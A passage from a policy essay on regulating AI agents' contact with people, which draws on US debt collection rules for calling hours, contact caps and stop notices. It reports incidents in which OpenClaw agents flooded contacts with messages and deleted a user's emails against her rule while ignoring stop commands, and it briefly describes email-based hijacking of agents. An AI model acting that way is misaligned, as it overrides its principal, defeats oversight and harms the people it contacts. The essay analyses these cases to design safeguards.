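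Savings on wages did not make up for the lower repayments, except on small debts, where AI callers were about as cost-effective as people. The calculation left out recruitment, training and software development, and the result could differ in a country with higher wages. Human callers made less effort as debts got older, but the software kept calling each borrower still in arrears almost twice a day for a year. In the United States, Regulation F would presume harassment if a hired collector called that often about one debt. Labour costs used to discourage collectors from pursuing small debts indefinitely, and AI agents largely remove that restraint.

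### How language models negotiate

Newer voice agents can hold a much freer conversation than the Chinese lender's script allowed. Two studies tested how language models negotiate over debts, though both used simulated debtors. In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 975 synthetic debt records modelled on a financial technology company's data. One model played the debtor, and fourteen others took turns as the collector. Each pair bargained over the discount, the size and date of the first payment, and the number of instalments.

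The models conceded more than two finance professionals did. They recovered an average of 87 to 96 per cent of the debt, compared with 98.5 per cent for the professionals, and most also accepted slower repayment. GPT-4o came fairly close to the professionals on recovery, but its agreements left debtors in worse financial health. The professionals recovered more money with less strain on debtors because they were better at working out what each person could afford.

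In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models as collectors with more difficult debtors. They used 1,000 real conversations to create 11,000 fictional debtors, many of them anxious, evasive or mistaken about the law. Most of the models reached agreement less than 75 per cent of the time, and they often conceded too much when they did. The models are older than the best now available, and a call cannot distress a simulated debtor, so the results are only a rough guide to current voice agents.

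Regulators should not count on AI collectors giving in easily, because both teams later trained models to collect more effectively. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to pay more attention to the amount and speed of recovery. Yang and colleagues trained DebtGPT using a score that combined repayment terms favourable to the creditor with the debtor's experience of the conversation. It performed about as well as GPT-4o. Including the debtor's experience is a good sign because it shows that a developer can reward courtesy as well as repayment, though a courteous agent could still tell a borrower's brother about the debt.

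### Whether the calls are lawful

A repayment rate does not show whether a collector broke the law or harmed anyone. A borrower who pays the same day may have remembered a forgotten bill, or may have gone without groceries. Choi and colleagues measured payments, promises to pay and call length. The two simulation studies used more than twenty measures between them, including the debtor's finances and satisfaction, but none covered whether the collector obeyed debt collection law.

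The FDCPA did not apply to the lender, but a US collection agency that used the Chinese script would soon be in legal trouble. If someone else answered the phone, the software asked how they knew the borrower and might ask them to pass on a message. The software might also mention the possibility of informing the borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues. The FDCPA tightly restricts contact with such people and bars collectors from threatening action they cannot legally take.

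The seven types of reply also did not include a request to stop calling. When a borrower complained about the calls, the software treated the reply as unclassifiable and moved to its closing words, which could include another reminder of the consequences of not paying.

A lawyer could find these faults by reading the script. An agent built on a language model is harder to check, because it composes its replies as it goes. ProCollect presumably didn't script its agent's lines about a giantess. A regulator would have to examine actual calls, or have testers pose as borrowers who have already paid, dispute the debt or ask the agent to stop.

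Checking calls on this scale is practical. The Chinese lender used AI to look for human callers who had falsely recorded a promise to pay, and human examiners confirmed the results. Each false record cost the caller 300 yuan, about 6 per cent of an average month's salary. A collector could check its AI agent's calls in the same way for spoken disputes the agent ignored or debts it discussed with the wrong person. Regulation F requires US collectors that record their calls to keep the recordings for three years, so much of the evidence an examiner would need should already exist.

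## Limits on when and how often a person may be contacted

Regulation F limits the hours at which a hired collector may contact someone and the number of calls it may make. The CFPB wrote these limits for businesses that mostly paid people to make contact. An AI agent can work through the night and make each additional call for almost nothing, so these limits matter more when an AI agent makes the contact.

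### Contact hours

The FDCPA's main rule on contact times is that a collector must not contact someone at a time it knows or should know is inconvenient. If the collector has no other information, the default contact hours are 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. at the person's location.

The official commentary in CFPB's *§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection* gives examples of how little it takes to override the default. In one, a collector receives a lender's note not to disturb a borrower on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The collector may not contact the borrower on those days, even though the borrower never told the collector anything. In another, a borrower answers the phone and says "I am busy". The collector asks when would be better and learns that weekends are bad and so are weekdays from 3 to 5 p.m. It must then avoid those times until the borrower says otherwise. A borrower can also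 allow calls at times the default rules out. For example, a nurse who works nights might ask for calls at 10 p.m. and none at noon.

This standard suits AI agents. An employee might overlook a note in a file, but software can check every note and past conversation before each call, so an operator could hardly argue that it had no way of knowing. But an operator may run hundreds of copies of an agent, and a nurse who tells one copy about her shifts shouldn't have to tell the others.

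New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection regulates debt collection in the city. Its *Notice of Adoption* (2026) treats all the collectors who work for one employer as a single collector when a rule depends on what a collector knows or how often it acts. A rule for AI agents could likewise treat all the agents that one operator runs as a single agent.

The "should know" test also works for recipients whom the default hours don't suit. A shop that closes at 5 p.m. gains nothing from a call at 8 p.m., and a restaurant may not want stock or booking enquiries during dinner service. Google publishes opening hours for millions of businesses, so it could not easily claim that it didn't know them when its assistant places a call.

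If a collector learns during a call that the time is bad, it may ask for a better time, but it may not ask the person to carry on anyway. This ban matters more for voice agents than for employees, because a developer can train software to keep people talking. Such training might reward replies like "It'll only take a minute." An operator could find every such reply by searching its transcripts.

Sometimes the person makes contact at a time they have ruled out. Suppose the borrower who objected to calls between 3 and 5 p.m. emails the collector at 3:30 on a Wednesday. The collector may answer once by email before 5 p.m., and again only if the borrower writes again. An automated reply counts as an answer, so a collector that sends "We have received your message" has to wait until 5 p.m. to send a useful answer, unless the borrower writes again. An AI agent could give the useful answer in its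 first reply.

The FCC's rules under the TCPA bar telephone solicitations to residential numbers before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., local time for the person called. A telephone solicitation is a call that encourages someone to buy or invest, so these limits don't cover an ordinary debt reminder.

### When the recipient's location is uncertain

Limits based on the recipient's local time are easy to apply only if the caller knows where the recipient is. Mobile numbers make that harder to know, because people keep them when they move. Under Regulation F, a collector with conflicting information about a person's location complies with the time limits if it makes contact only at times that would be acceptable in every place the information suggests.

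The CFPB gives the example of a person with an Eastern area code and a home address in the Pacific time zone. The collector must wait until 8 a.m. Pacific, which is 11 a.m. Eastern, and stop at 9 p.m. Eastern. That leaves 10 hours instead of the usual 13. Each extra hour of time difference takes away one more:

| Where the person might be | Permitted times | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern | 13 |
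| New York or Denver | 10 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern | 11 |
| New York or Los Angeles | 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern | 10 |
| New York or Honolulu, in winter | 1 p.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern | 8 |
| Los Angeles or London, in winter | 4 p.m. to 9 p.m. in London | 5 |
| Los Angeles, London or Beijing | None | 0 |

In the last case, the three cities, Los Angeles, London and Beijing, are eight hours apart in winter. When calls can begin in Los Angeles at 8 a.m., it is 4 p.m. in London and already midnight in Beijing. When calls can begin in Beijing at 8 a.m., it is midnight in London. Any two cities share some permitted time, because calls are barred for 11 hours a day in each, which rules out at most 22 of the 24 hours, but the barred hours in three cities can cover the whole day.

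Debt collectors usually have some evidence of where a person is, since the lender's file normally includes a home address. An AI agent that finds people online may have only an email address, and one ending in ".com" could belong to someone anywhere. Regulation F's safe course depends on the places where the collector's information indicates the person might be, and such an address doesn't indicate any. If the agent must therefore treat every country as a possible location, it can never lawfully write, because no hour is permitted in all of them, but if it can disregard every country, the hours rule can't be applied.

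The agent could look for clues to the recipient's location. Git, which many programmers use to track changes to code, normally records a time zone with each change, so AI Village's agents could probably have worked out roughly where many of their recipients lived. But a rule that rewarded this would encourage operators to gather location data about strangers, and most people would rather get an email at 3 a.m. than have an unknown agent work out where they live.

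Some regulators avoid the problem by using a fixed clock. If a collector doesn't know a debtor's normal waking hours, Massachusetts allows calls only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time. New York City's amended rule also uses Eastern time instead of the consumer's local time. This is simple because the people these rules protect mostly live in one time zone, but it works less well when they travel. A New Yorker on holiday in Los Angeles could get a call at 5 a.m., which is 8 a.m. in New York, unless the collector knew or should have known about the trip. Any fixed clock would be arbitrary for an agent that writes to people all over the world.

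A better rule for AI agents would depend on the medium. An operator that doesn't know where someone is could be allowed to email them at any time but not to phone them. The operator would then have a reason to ask the person what hours are convenient, which is less intrusive than inferring their location from other data.

### Whether night-time email does any harm

Regulation F limits the hours for emails and texts based on when the collector sends a message, not when the person sees it. A collector may therefore send an email at 8:55 p.m. that someone opens at midnight, but may not send one at 3 a.m. The obvious objection is that a 3 a.m. email usually goes unread until morning.

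It still makes sense to regulate when a message is sent. The sender controls the sending time and can prove it afterwards, but usually can't tell when someone will look at their phone. Compliance is also easy, because software can hold a message until 8 a.m. But the objection is mostly right about email, which people can easily silence. It is much weaker for texts, since many people leave their phones on overnight in case of a family emergency, and it fails for calls.

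The possibility of a conversation is a stronger reason to limit the hours of contact. A human collector who emailed at 11 p.m. would rarely be there to discuss it at 2 a.m., but an AI agent can reply within seconds and start negotiating. Someone lying awake worrying about money is in a poor state to judge a repayment plan. The rule of one reply per message might not help, because an agent that ended each reply with a question could keep the exchange going for hours without sending two messages in a row.

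A rule for AI agents should therefore limit what an agent may do at night. Outside the permitted hours, an agent could answer a question but would have to wait until morning to ask for money or agreement. This would protect people better than a ban on sending email at night, and would not depend on whether a notification woke anyone. The agent would still need to know roughly what the local time was, which it could ask once the recipient had replied.

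These protections make less sense between people who know each other. If a woman asks her assistant at 11 p.m. to tell a friend that she'll be late for breakfast, the friend would probably prefer to hear that night. The user can judge better than a legislature when a friend will mind being contacted.

### Seven calls in seven days

The FDCPA's ban on repeated calls gives no number. Regulation F supplies one through a presumption, which is a conclusion the law draws from a fact unless evidence rebuts it. According to CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a collector appears to break the ban if it does either of two things:

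- calls a person about a particular debt more than seven times within seven consecutive days
- calls within seven days of having spoken to the person about that debt, counting the day of the conversation as day one.

A collector that stays within both limits is instead presumed not to have called too often. If it speaks to someone on Thursday 13 August, for example, it can safely call again on Thursday 20 August. An unanswered call counts if it makes the phone ring or reaches voicemail, but not if it gets a busy signal.

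Evidence can rebut the presumption either way. Seven calls in one day, or two unanswered calls within five minutes, may amount to harassment even if the collector made no more than seven calls that week. Calls to someone who has already said they don't owe the debt may also amount to harassment. But a collector may have a good reason for an extra call, such as a line that dropped in the middle of a long negotiation or a payment that failed the day before the lender's late fee applies. Under the commentary, a "one-time only" discount that expires the next day doesn't justify an extra call if the collector could have kept the offer open.

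That last example would be useful in a rule for AI agents. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any extra call, so recording one should not be enough. The reason should involve something outside the control of the operator and its principal, such as a road closure that delays a delivery. A sale that the principal chose to end at midnight would not qualify.

People can also agree to more calls. If someone says "call back on Monday", the collector's calls do not count toward the numerical limit while that consent is in effect. The consent lasts for at most seven days and ends with the next conversation. In one of the commentary's examples, a borrower emails to say that the collector can call about repayment options. The collector then makes eight unanswered calls in three days, and none of them counts. Few agencies would pay someone to do that, but an AI agent could do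 it routinely. A rule for AI agents should treat "call me" as permission for one conversation and a small number of attempts to have it.

The limit applies to each debt separately. A collector pursuing one medical debt and two credit card debts may make 21 unanswered calls to the same person in a week and still be presumed to comply. It can assign each unanswered call to whichever debt is still under the limit, even if it meant to discuss more than one. Student loans that shared an account number count as one debt. Counting by debt is somewhat fair to collectors, because if each agency were limited to seven calls per person, an agency with three debts would have to divide seven calls among them, while three agencies with one debt each could make 21 in total. But the person can receive 21 calls a week whether one agency is collecting the three debts or three agencies are.

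A limit on contacts per debt cannot be applied to an AI agent that contacts people about other matters. If a rule set a limit per "matter" or "purpose" instead, an operator could get around it by describing the next message as a different matter. Contacts per recipient are easier to count and harder to manipulate.

Texts and emails don't count towards the seven calls, because the presumption interprets a part of the FDCPA that deals with telephone calls. They can still break the general ban on harassment. The CFPB thinks that ban likely covers numerous unsolicited texts a day for several days, and the combined effect of seven unanswered calls and several emails in a week. Neither example sets a maximum number of messages, so the federal rule provides a general principle but no numerical limit for AI agents that mainly write.

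### New York City's weekly cap

New York City's DCWP published a rule in February 2026 that sets a numerical limit on written messages as well as calls. It allows three contacts in seven days, whether by phone, text, email or social media, not counting letters. The rule is not yet in force. It was due to start on 1 September, but in August DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) proposed moving the date to 1 January 2027 to give the agency time to answer questions and collectors time to adapt their systems. The city's page for the rule, *Further Amendments of Debt Collector Rules*, now gives the January date.

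New York City's new debt collection rule is in one respect weaker than the rule it replaces, although the city's *Consumer Bill of Rights* advertises it as part of "the strongest protections in the country". For more than 45 years the city has treated more than two communications a week with the same consumer as excessive. The new limit is three a week for each account, so a collector with three accounts for the same person could contact them nine times a week. DCWP made this change after the industry complained that an earlier draft counted contacts differently for debt buyers than for other collectors. Consumer groups had wanted a single limit for each person.

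| | Regulation F | New York City now | New York City from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Phone calls, answered or not | Communications by any medium, with some exceptions | Contacts and attempts by any medium except post |
| Weekly limit | Seven | Two | Three |
| The limit applies to | Each debt | Each consumer | Each account |
| After the person responds | No calls for seven days after a conversation | Replies to the person don't count | No further unprompted contact in that seven-day period |
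| Effect of exceeding it | Presumption of harassment | Excessive unless the collector knows of circumstances to the contrary | Violation, unless an exception or written consent applies |

Counting contacts across media is the most useful part of the city's approach. Under Regulation F, a collector that runs out of calls can switch to texts, and an AI agent can switch even more easily. The city also requires collection agencies to keep a searchable record of every contact and attempt in every medium. Inspectors can use these records to check the total, and software produces them as it works.

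DCWP supports the stricter cap with complaints that New Yorkers made to the CFPB about how collectors contacted them, which rose from 85 in the year from December 2021 to 289 in the year from December 2024. These complaints show that some people still feel harassed under Regulation F, but they are weak evidence for a cap of three, because they more than tripled while the city's cap of two was in force. Collectors may have ignored the cap, or more people may have learned how to complain. DCWP has better evidence from CFPB examiners, who found collectors harassing people without exceeding seven calls in seven days.

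The industry's main objection is that the new cap is absolute. Donald Maurice, a lawyer for a trade association of companies that buy and collect debts, described the city's limits as "speech bans and restrictions". In *Testimony of Donald Maurice* (2025), he complained that a fourth communication would violate the rule "outright". Regulation F, by contrast, lets a collector explain why it made an eighth call.

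This objection would be stronger against a cap on all AI agents, because agents also send political messages, questions from journalists and notes of thanks, and US courts usually give such speech more constitutional protection than commercial speech. A presumption would probably be easier to defend for those messages, because the sender could still justify an extra one. A fixed cap is better for messages that sell something or ask for money, because a programmer can build it into the agent and a recipient can tell when the operator has exceeded it.

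### When another message costs almost nothing

A business keeps contacting someone as long as it expects to gain more from the next attempt than the attempt costs. For example, ProCollect's voice agent asked Ben to pay $266. An agency that kept a quarter of that sum would earn $66.50. If an employee's call cost the agency $2, at least 3 per cent of calls would have to lead to full payment for calling to be worthwhile. If an AI agent's call cost 5 cents, one success in about 1,300 calls would be enough.

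These costs are invented, but the principle doesn't depend on the exact figures. Once wages no longer discourage extra calls, only the legal limit stops them, and an operator has reason to use its whole allowance every week.

Regulation F's call limit and New York City's new cap on contacts both apply week by week, so neither limits the total over a longer period. A collector could make seven unanswered calls a week about one debt, or 364 a year, without exceeding Regulation F's weekly number. New York City's cap would allow 156 contacts a year. A court could still find that such persistence amounts to harassment, especially if the person had objected, but someone would have to bring the case.

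A rule for AI agents could make up for the missing wages by requiring a longer wait after each unanswered message. Suppose an agent had to wait a week after its first message, two weeks after the second, and twice as long after each one that followed. It could then send six unanswered messages in the first year, on days 0, 7, 21, 49, 105 and 217. A reply that invited further contact would reset the schedule. The rule would need an exception for contact the person has requested, such as a clinic's reminders to a patient with weekly appointments.

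A limit on contacts is fairer to small operators than a charge for each message, and it protects recipients from senders of any size. A charge would restore the cost of contacting people more directly, but it would fall equally on useful and useless messages, and a company with a lot to gain would pay it.

### Forty senders with one message each

None of these limits caps the total number of messages a person receives from different senders, a weakness critics also found in the political-call petition. If forty companies each send the same person one AI-written email on the same morning, that person receives forty emails even though every company has complied with Regulation F's limit, New York City's cap and the schedule of growing intervals.

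A rule could prevent this more easily if the forty senders share an operator. If forty people ask Google whether the same shop has a certain lamp in stock, there are forty principals, but Google makes all the calls. It can call the shop once and give everyone the same answer, and a limit on how often each operator may call would give it a reason to do so.

A single weekly limit on how often a contractor may contact a person would work badly if the contractor runs agents for many unrelated businesses. A furniture shop's sales messages could use up the week's allowance and prevent a hospital from confirming an operation. For contractors, it makes more sense to limit each business separately. For a loosely directed agent, the limit needs to apply to the operator, across all the operator's agents and goals. Otherwise an operator could double its allowance by starting a second agent.

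If the forty companies use separate software, none of them can see the total, but the recipient's email provider or phone company can. A shared list of people who refuse all agents would be too drastic for many, but it could also let each person set a weekly limit, say five messages from agents they have never dealt with. Every operator would check how many remained before sending. The fastest senders would tend to use up the five messages, though, and they may not be the ones the person would most like to hear from. Companies with an existing customer relationship would therefore need a separate limit.

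### The OpenClaw message flood

All these limits assume that an agent does roughly what its operator wants, but agents don't always do so. In late January 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run themselves, to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

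OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) that the tool was unfinished and "meant for tech savvy people". Boyd was tech savvy, and he later changed the code himself to make it safer. *OpenClaw 2.0* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the project's announcement of a major new version in September, which reworked messaging and security, among many other things. The flood is therefore evidence about an early version of OpenClaw and doesn't show how it behaves today.

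If Boyd's agent had been collecting a debt, its flood of messages would have violated New York City's new rule from the fourth message about an account in a week. The numerical limit in the federal Regulation F would not have applied, because the agent placed no calls, and Boyd's wife would have had to rely on the general ban on harassment. But no legal limit would have prevented the flood by deterring Boyd, who was the agent's operator and principal, because he was also one of the flood's victims and already had good reason to stop it.

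A limit in the software would have worked better. The code that sends messages could count them and block a fourth, whatever the AI model decided. An instruction in the model's prompt is less reliable because the model might misread it or lose track. Contact rules for AI agents should therefore require this kind of counter. A regulator could test it by telling the agent to send too many messages and checking whether they arrive.

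The messages to Boyd's other contacts also show that weekly limits restrict how often an agent contacts one person but not how many people it contacts. If each of those people received only one or two messages, the agent stayed within even New York City's limit. The same is true of AI Village's Christmas emails, which bothered people mostly because they received any at all. Debt collection law never needed to limit the number of people contacted, because a collector can pursue only the people who appear to owe the debts it holds.

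An agent with a vague goal has no such list, so it needs a daily limit on how many strangers it can contact. Ten might be more than enough for a personal assistant but far too few for a company recalling a dangerous product. The operator could set a higher limit in advance if it could name the group it needed to reach. A person would then at least have to judge a mass mailing worthwhile before the agent began sending it.

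### When the recipient's software answers

Some recipients will soon have their own software handle much of this contact. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT can now control Messages on the Mac for some reason* (2026) reported in August that Mac users could give ChatGPT their whole message history and have it write texts for them. If a recipient's assistant deals with a delivery company's agent at 3 a.m. and waits until breakfast to mention it, the contact doesn't disturb the recipient's sleep.

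Limits on contact hours would matter less if an AI assistant received a person's messages, but the sender usually can't tell whether software or a person will receive its message. The assistant might also wake its user to ask for a decision. It is safer to keep the limits by default and let recipients opt out. Regulation F already lets a person consent to contact at other times if they tell the collector directly. A rule for AI agents could let a person's assistant give that consent, provided the person had authorised it to do so. The sender's agent should not be able to obtain consent merely by persuading the assistant.

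Limits on frequency would still matter even if an AI assistant can read forty messages quickly, because its user may pay for the computing and important messages become easier to miss. Two agents could also keep replying to each other indefinitely. New York City's cap would not necessarily stop them, because it excludes every reply to the consumer within a live chat. That exception made sense when a person would eventually tire of typing. A rule could cap the number of consecutive automatic replies between agents and require a person to approve any more.

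## The right to make contact stop

A collector that respects every limit on hours and frequency can still contact a debtor every week for years. A stop notice permanently ends most contact. The programmers whom AI Village's agents emailed would probably have wanted this part of the FDCPA most.

### How a stop notice works in debt collection

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1692c. Communication in connection with debt collection*, a person can end contact by telling a collector in writing that they want it to stop or that they refuse to pay. They don't have to give a reason or dispute the debt. The collector may then contact them about that debt only to say that it is ending its efforts, that it or the creditor may use a remedy they ordinarily use (such as a lawsuit), or that one of them intends to use a particular remedy.

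The notice doesn't cancel the debt or take away the power to sue. In *Heintz v. Jenkins*, a 1995 case about a bank's lawyer, the U.S. Supreme Court thought it would be strange if a borrower could halt a lawsuit by refusing to hear about it, and concluded that the exceptions for remedies already prevent that (Harrison 2020, *Regulating Robocalls and Modern Debt Collection Practices*).

A notice takes effect when the collector receives it. In an example from the CFPB, a person mails a notice on 3 August, the collector emails them on 4 August, and the notice arrives on 6 August, so the email is lawful. An electronic notice counts as written only if the person sends it through a medium in which the collector accepts messages. Some messages can continue after a notice because other laws require them, such as a mortgage servicer's periodic statements to a borrower who has told it to stop contact.

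Regulation F adds several narrower refusals, which let a person limit contact without ending it:

| What the person refuses | How they refuse it | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contact about a debt | In writing | Nearly all messages from that collector about that debt | Notices about remedies, and contact about other debts |
| One medium, such as phone calls | In speech or writing | Calls | Letters, emails and texts |
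| One email address or mobile number | By the opt-out method in the message | Emails or texts to that address or number | Messages sent elsewhere |
| Contact at home | In speech or writing | Letters to the home and calls to its landline | Emails and mobile calls, unless the collector knows the person is at home |

Only a refusal of all contact has to be in writing. Someone on the phone could apparently refuse calls, texts, emails and letters one by one and be almost as well protected. A spoken "don't contact me about this again" is not a stop notice, but the CFPB treats it as possible evidence that later calls were harassment, even if the collector stayed within the limit of seven calls a week. A rule for AI agents should treat spoken refusals like written ones, for the same reason it should treat spoken disputes like written ones.

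It should also copy the principle that a refusal to pay is enough to end contact. If a charity's agent asks for a donation and the person answers "I'm not giving you anything", the agent should stop contacting them, even if they never say "stop". If a reply is unclear, such as "not now", the agent could ask one question to find out what the person meant, but it shouldn't use the question to change their mind.

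Harrison describes *Clark v. Capital Credit & Collection Services*, in which a federal appeals court held that a consumer who asked a collector to stop and later contacted it had waived the right to make contact stop. Another appeals court applied that ruling to a collector that made five calls after a borrower reopened the discussion, and found no harassment. This would be a poor rule for AI agents. Someone who replies "How did you get my address?" has made contact but is unlikely to want another sales pitch. The agent should answer the question and then stop contacting them.

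### Whether collectors stop when asked

The best evidence comes from the CFPB's *Consumer Experiences with Debt Collection* (2017), which reports a survey conducted between December 2014 and March 2015. About 20 per cent of the people invited took part, and the CFPB weighted their 2,132 responses to represent everyone with a credit record. Among people contacted about a debt in the previous year, 42 per cent had asked at least one creditor or collector to stop contacting them. Only a quarter of those who asked said that the contact stopped.

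The survey results don't establish that debt collectors broke the law on a large scale. The CFPB announced that three in four of those who asked for contact to stop reported that debt collectors "did not honor their request", but the question also covered creditors, most of whom the FDCPA doesn't bind. In addition, 87 per cent of those who asked had made their latest request only by phone or in person, which did not meet the Act's requirement for written notice. At most 13 per cent had written, and the CFPB didn't report separately whether contact stopped for them.

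The survey suggests that most people expect "stop" to work when they say it aloud. Under a written-notice rule for AI agents, people would also be disappointed, and more often, because agents now make so many of the calls.

In 2017 consumers made 227,917 complaints about debt collectors who kept calling after a "stop calling" notice, compared with 210,238 about repeated calls, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Complaints About Debt Collection* (2019). Nobody had verified these complaints, and some people may have given notice only by phone. The figures also predate the current Regulation F, which made it easier to refuse texts and emails.

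### Whom a stop notice should bind

The FDCPA puts the duty to stop on the collector that received the notice. If the creditor moves the account to another agency, nothing in the wording requires the new agency to stop until the person writes again. Similarly, the CFPB doesn't let a collector rely on permission that a person gave to the creditor or to an earlier collector. Requiring new permission protects the person, but making them repeat a refusal wears them down. A rule for AI agents should let permission lapse when a new agent takes over but keep a refusal in force.

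A notice to stop has to bind the business that the agent contacts people for, including any agent the business uses later. A notice that bound only one running copy of an agent would be worthless, since a copy may exist for a few minutes and the operator can start another. Binding only the operator is better but not enough. Suppose a gym hires a contractor whose agent texts former members, and one of them replies "stop". If her notice bound only the contractor, the gym could hire a second contractor the following month and text her again. The contractor should also have to pass the notice on to the gym.

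Congress passed a rule of this kind for mail in 1967. A householder who objected to certain advertisements could obtain an order against the sender and its "agents or assigns", meaning the people who acted for it or took over its business. The order required them to delete the householder's name from their mailing lists and barred them from selling or exchanging any list that included it. Similar wording would stop an operator from escaping a notice by selling its contacts to a new company.

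Some operators act for so many principals that a notice naming one of them achieves little. A shop owner who asks Google's assistant not to call again about a lamp doesn't care which user wanted the lamp. Google lets a business turn off its automated calls in the settings of its Business Profile, the listing that appears in Google's search results and maps. The setting stops calls made for any user, and customers can still ring the shop themselves. But it only helps owners who know it exists, so telling the agent during a call should have the same effect.

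If the gym's contractor also sends appointment reminders for a hospital, a "stop" that covered everything the contractor sends would be too broad. A sensible default would be for "stop" to cover the principal named in the message, or everything the operator sends if no principal is named. When van Rossum wrote "Stop." to one of AI Village's agents, he had no reason to distinguish that agent from the others, or that day's goal from the next, so his notice should have covered every agent Sage ran.

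The subject of a message matters more when the recipient is an existing customer than when they are a stranger. Under the FDCPA, a notice to stop contact applies to one debt. A bank's customer may well want to stop marketing but keep fraud alerts, as the FCC's new rules on automated calls allow, so the bank's agent could offer that choice once. A stranger has no account to receive alerts about, so the agent should treat a refusal as applying to all further contact.

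### Keeping the list outside the model

A language model retains no information between sessions unless other software stores it and supplies it again. An agent may therefore tell someone that it will never write again and then write the next morning. The remedy is a suppression list, a stored list of people whom the operator must not contact.

When a notice to stop contact arrives, the software adds the address, the principal the notice concerns and the time to a list. The code that sends messages looks up each recipient in this list and blocks the message if it finds a match, whatever the model has written. All copies of the agent need to use the same list, and the check has to happen at the moment of sending so that it also catches messages already waiting to go out.

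A mishap in February 2026 shows why the list belongs in the sending code and not in the model's instructions. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was managing her email with OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that flooded Chris Boyd's contacts with messages. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, the agent broke a safety rule she had set and deleted hundreds of her emails. She repeatedly told it remotely to stop, but it continued until she intervened at the computer itself. Yue said the agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed a long session to save space.

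Unlike a recipient, Yue was the agent's principal and operator, an expert in the field, and close enough to reach the machine. If typing "stop" doesn't reliably work for an agent's owner, a law that only requires agents to read and follow such messages will leave some recipients unprotected.

Developers already build checks that could help enforce a stop notice. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, named dots, whose users can set custom rules, and a separate check that runs before a dot acts. A stop notice would require the same kind of check to include the recipient's refusal, without letting the user remove it.

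A suppression list creates a privacy risk of its own because it records who wants to be left alone. The operator can reduce the risk by storing a hash of each address, a code that software can compute from the address but can't easily turn back into it. Hashing protects phone numbers less well, since someone who steals the list can compute the code for every possible number and look for matches. It also won't reveal that two addresses belong to the same person. An operator that already knows they do should have to block both, but it shouldn't search for others, because tracking down every address a person uses would be worse for that person than an occasional stray email.

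Earlier laws gave companies about a month to stop contacting someone. Orders under the 1967 postal law took effect after thirty days, and Harrison notes that telemarketers update their lists from the National Do Not Call Registry every 31 days. Those delays made sense when clerks had to edit printed lists, but an AI agent's operator should be able to block the next message as soon as a person asks for contact to stop.

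### Why an agent may disregard a stranger's request

Developers train AI models not to follow instructions from outsiders, because an agent that obeyed every email it read could be hijacked by one that told it to forward its user's bank statements. But "stop contacting me" is also an instruction from an outsider, so the same training could lead an agent to ignore it.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, centers on a ranking called the chain of command. When instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, the model resolves the conflict according to the authority level of each, as *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains. The recipient of an agent's message has no authority in this ranking. Under the 2024 version, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes, the model had to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool output "as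 information rather than instructions to follow". That rule would normally cover replies to an agent that checks an inbox, because the agent receives them as tool output.

OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking essentially unchanged. Manipulation by outsiders is now a separate category of risk.

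An agent that treats a reply as information still learns from it that the person doesn't want to be contacted, and OpenAI gives its models some reason to care. One stated goal in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to prevent serious harm to "users or others". The new version has five core values, including care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Leaving people alone when they ask is a very basic social norm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company also wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, and a user who says "email these fifty people" has seldom said what to do if one of them objects.

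Problems arise when the user gives an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz explains that a user can explicitly override user-level principles, and that context alone can override weaker guidelines. In the latest revision, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects down to the user level. An agent may therefore keep messaging someone if its user has told it to continue until that person answers.

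Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude should follow instructions from Anthropic, the business that deploys it and the user, and treat instructions from anyone else as information to weigh. It should still care about other people in a conversation. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. A Claude agent that followed this guidance would probably respect most requests to stop, but Anthropic doesn't give the recipient a right to make it stop.

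A statute could supply the authority that recipients lack to make an agent stop. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of the law in its top-level rules, which users can't override. If it were illegal to write to someone after a stop notice, the model could treat the recipient's message as notice rather than as an order, and refuse its user on legal grounds. An agent working for a hired collector already has those grounds, whereas an agent that sends thank-you notes could refuse only out of courtesy.

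Letting strangers stop an agent's messages carries little risk, because a stop notice ends only the messages to its sender. A forged notice could do some harm, such as cutting off a patient's reminders from a clinic. The agent could guard against this by sending one confirmation to the address it has on file. Regulation F already allows a collector to confirm an electronic opt-out once, if the confirmation contains nothing else. A request that covers other people, such as "stop emailing everyone at this company", should have no automatic effect unless the sender can show the authority to speak for them.

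Agents can also go wrong by treating a real recipient as possibly simulated. Mowshowitz quotes a new top-level rule that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even if a task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that follows this rule has less reason to treat an angry reply as part of an exercise. The new version also includes a note against using delegation to get around restrictions. A stop notice would need the same protection, since an agent barred from writing to someone could have another agent do it.

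### The right to reach a human

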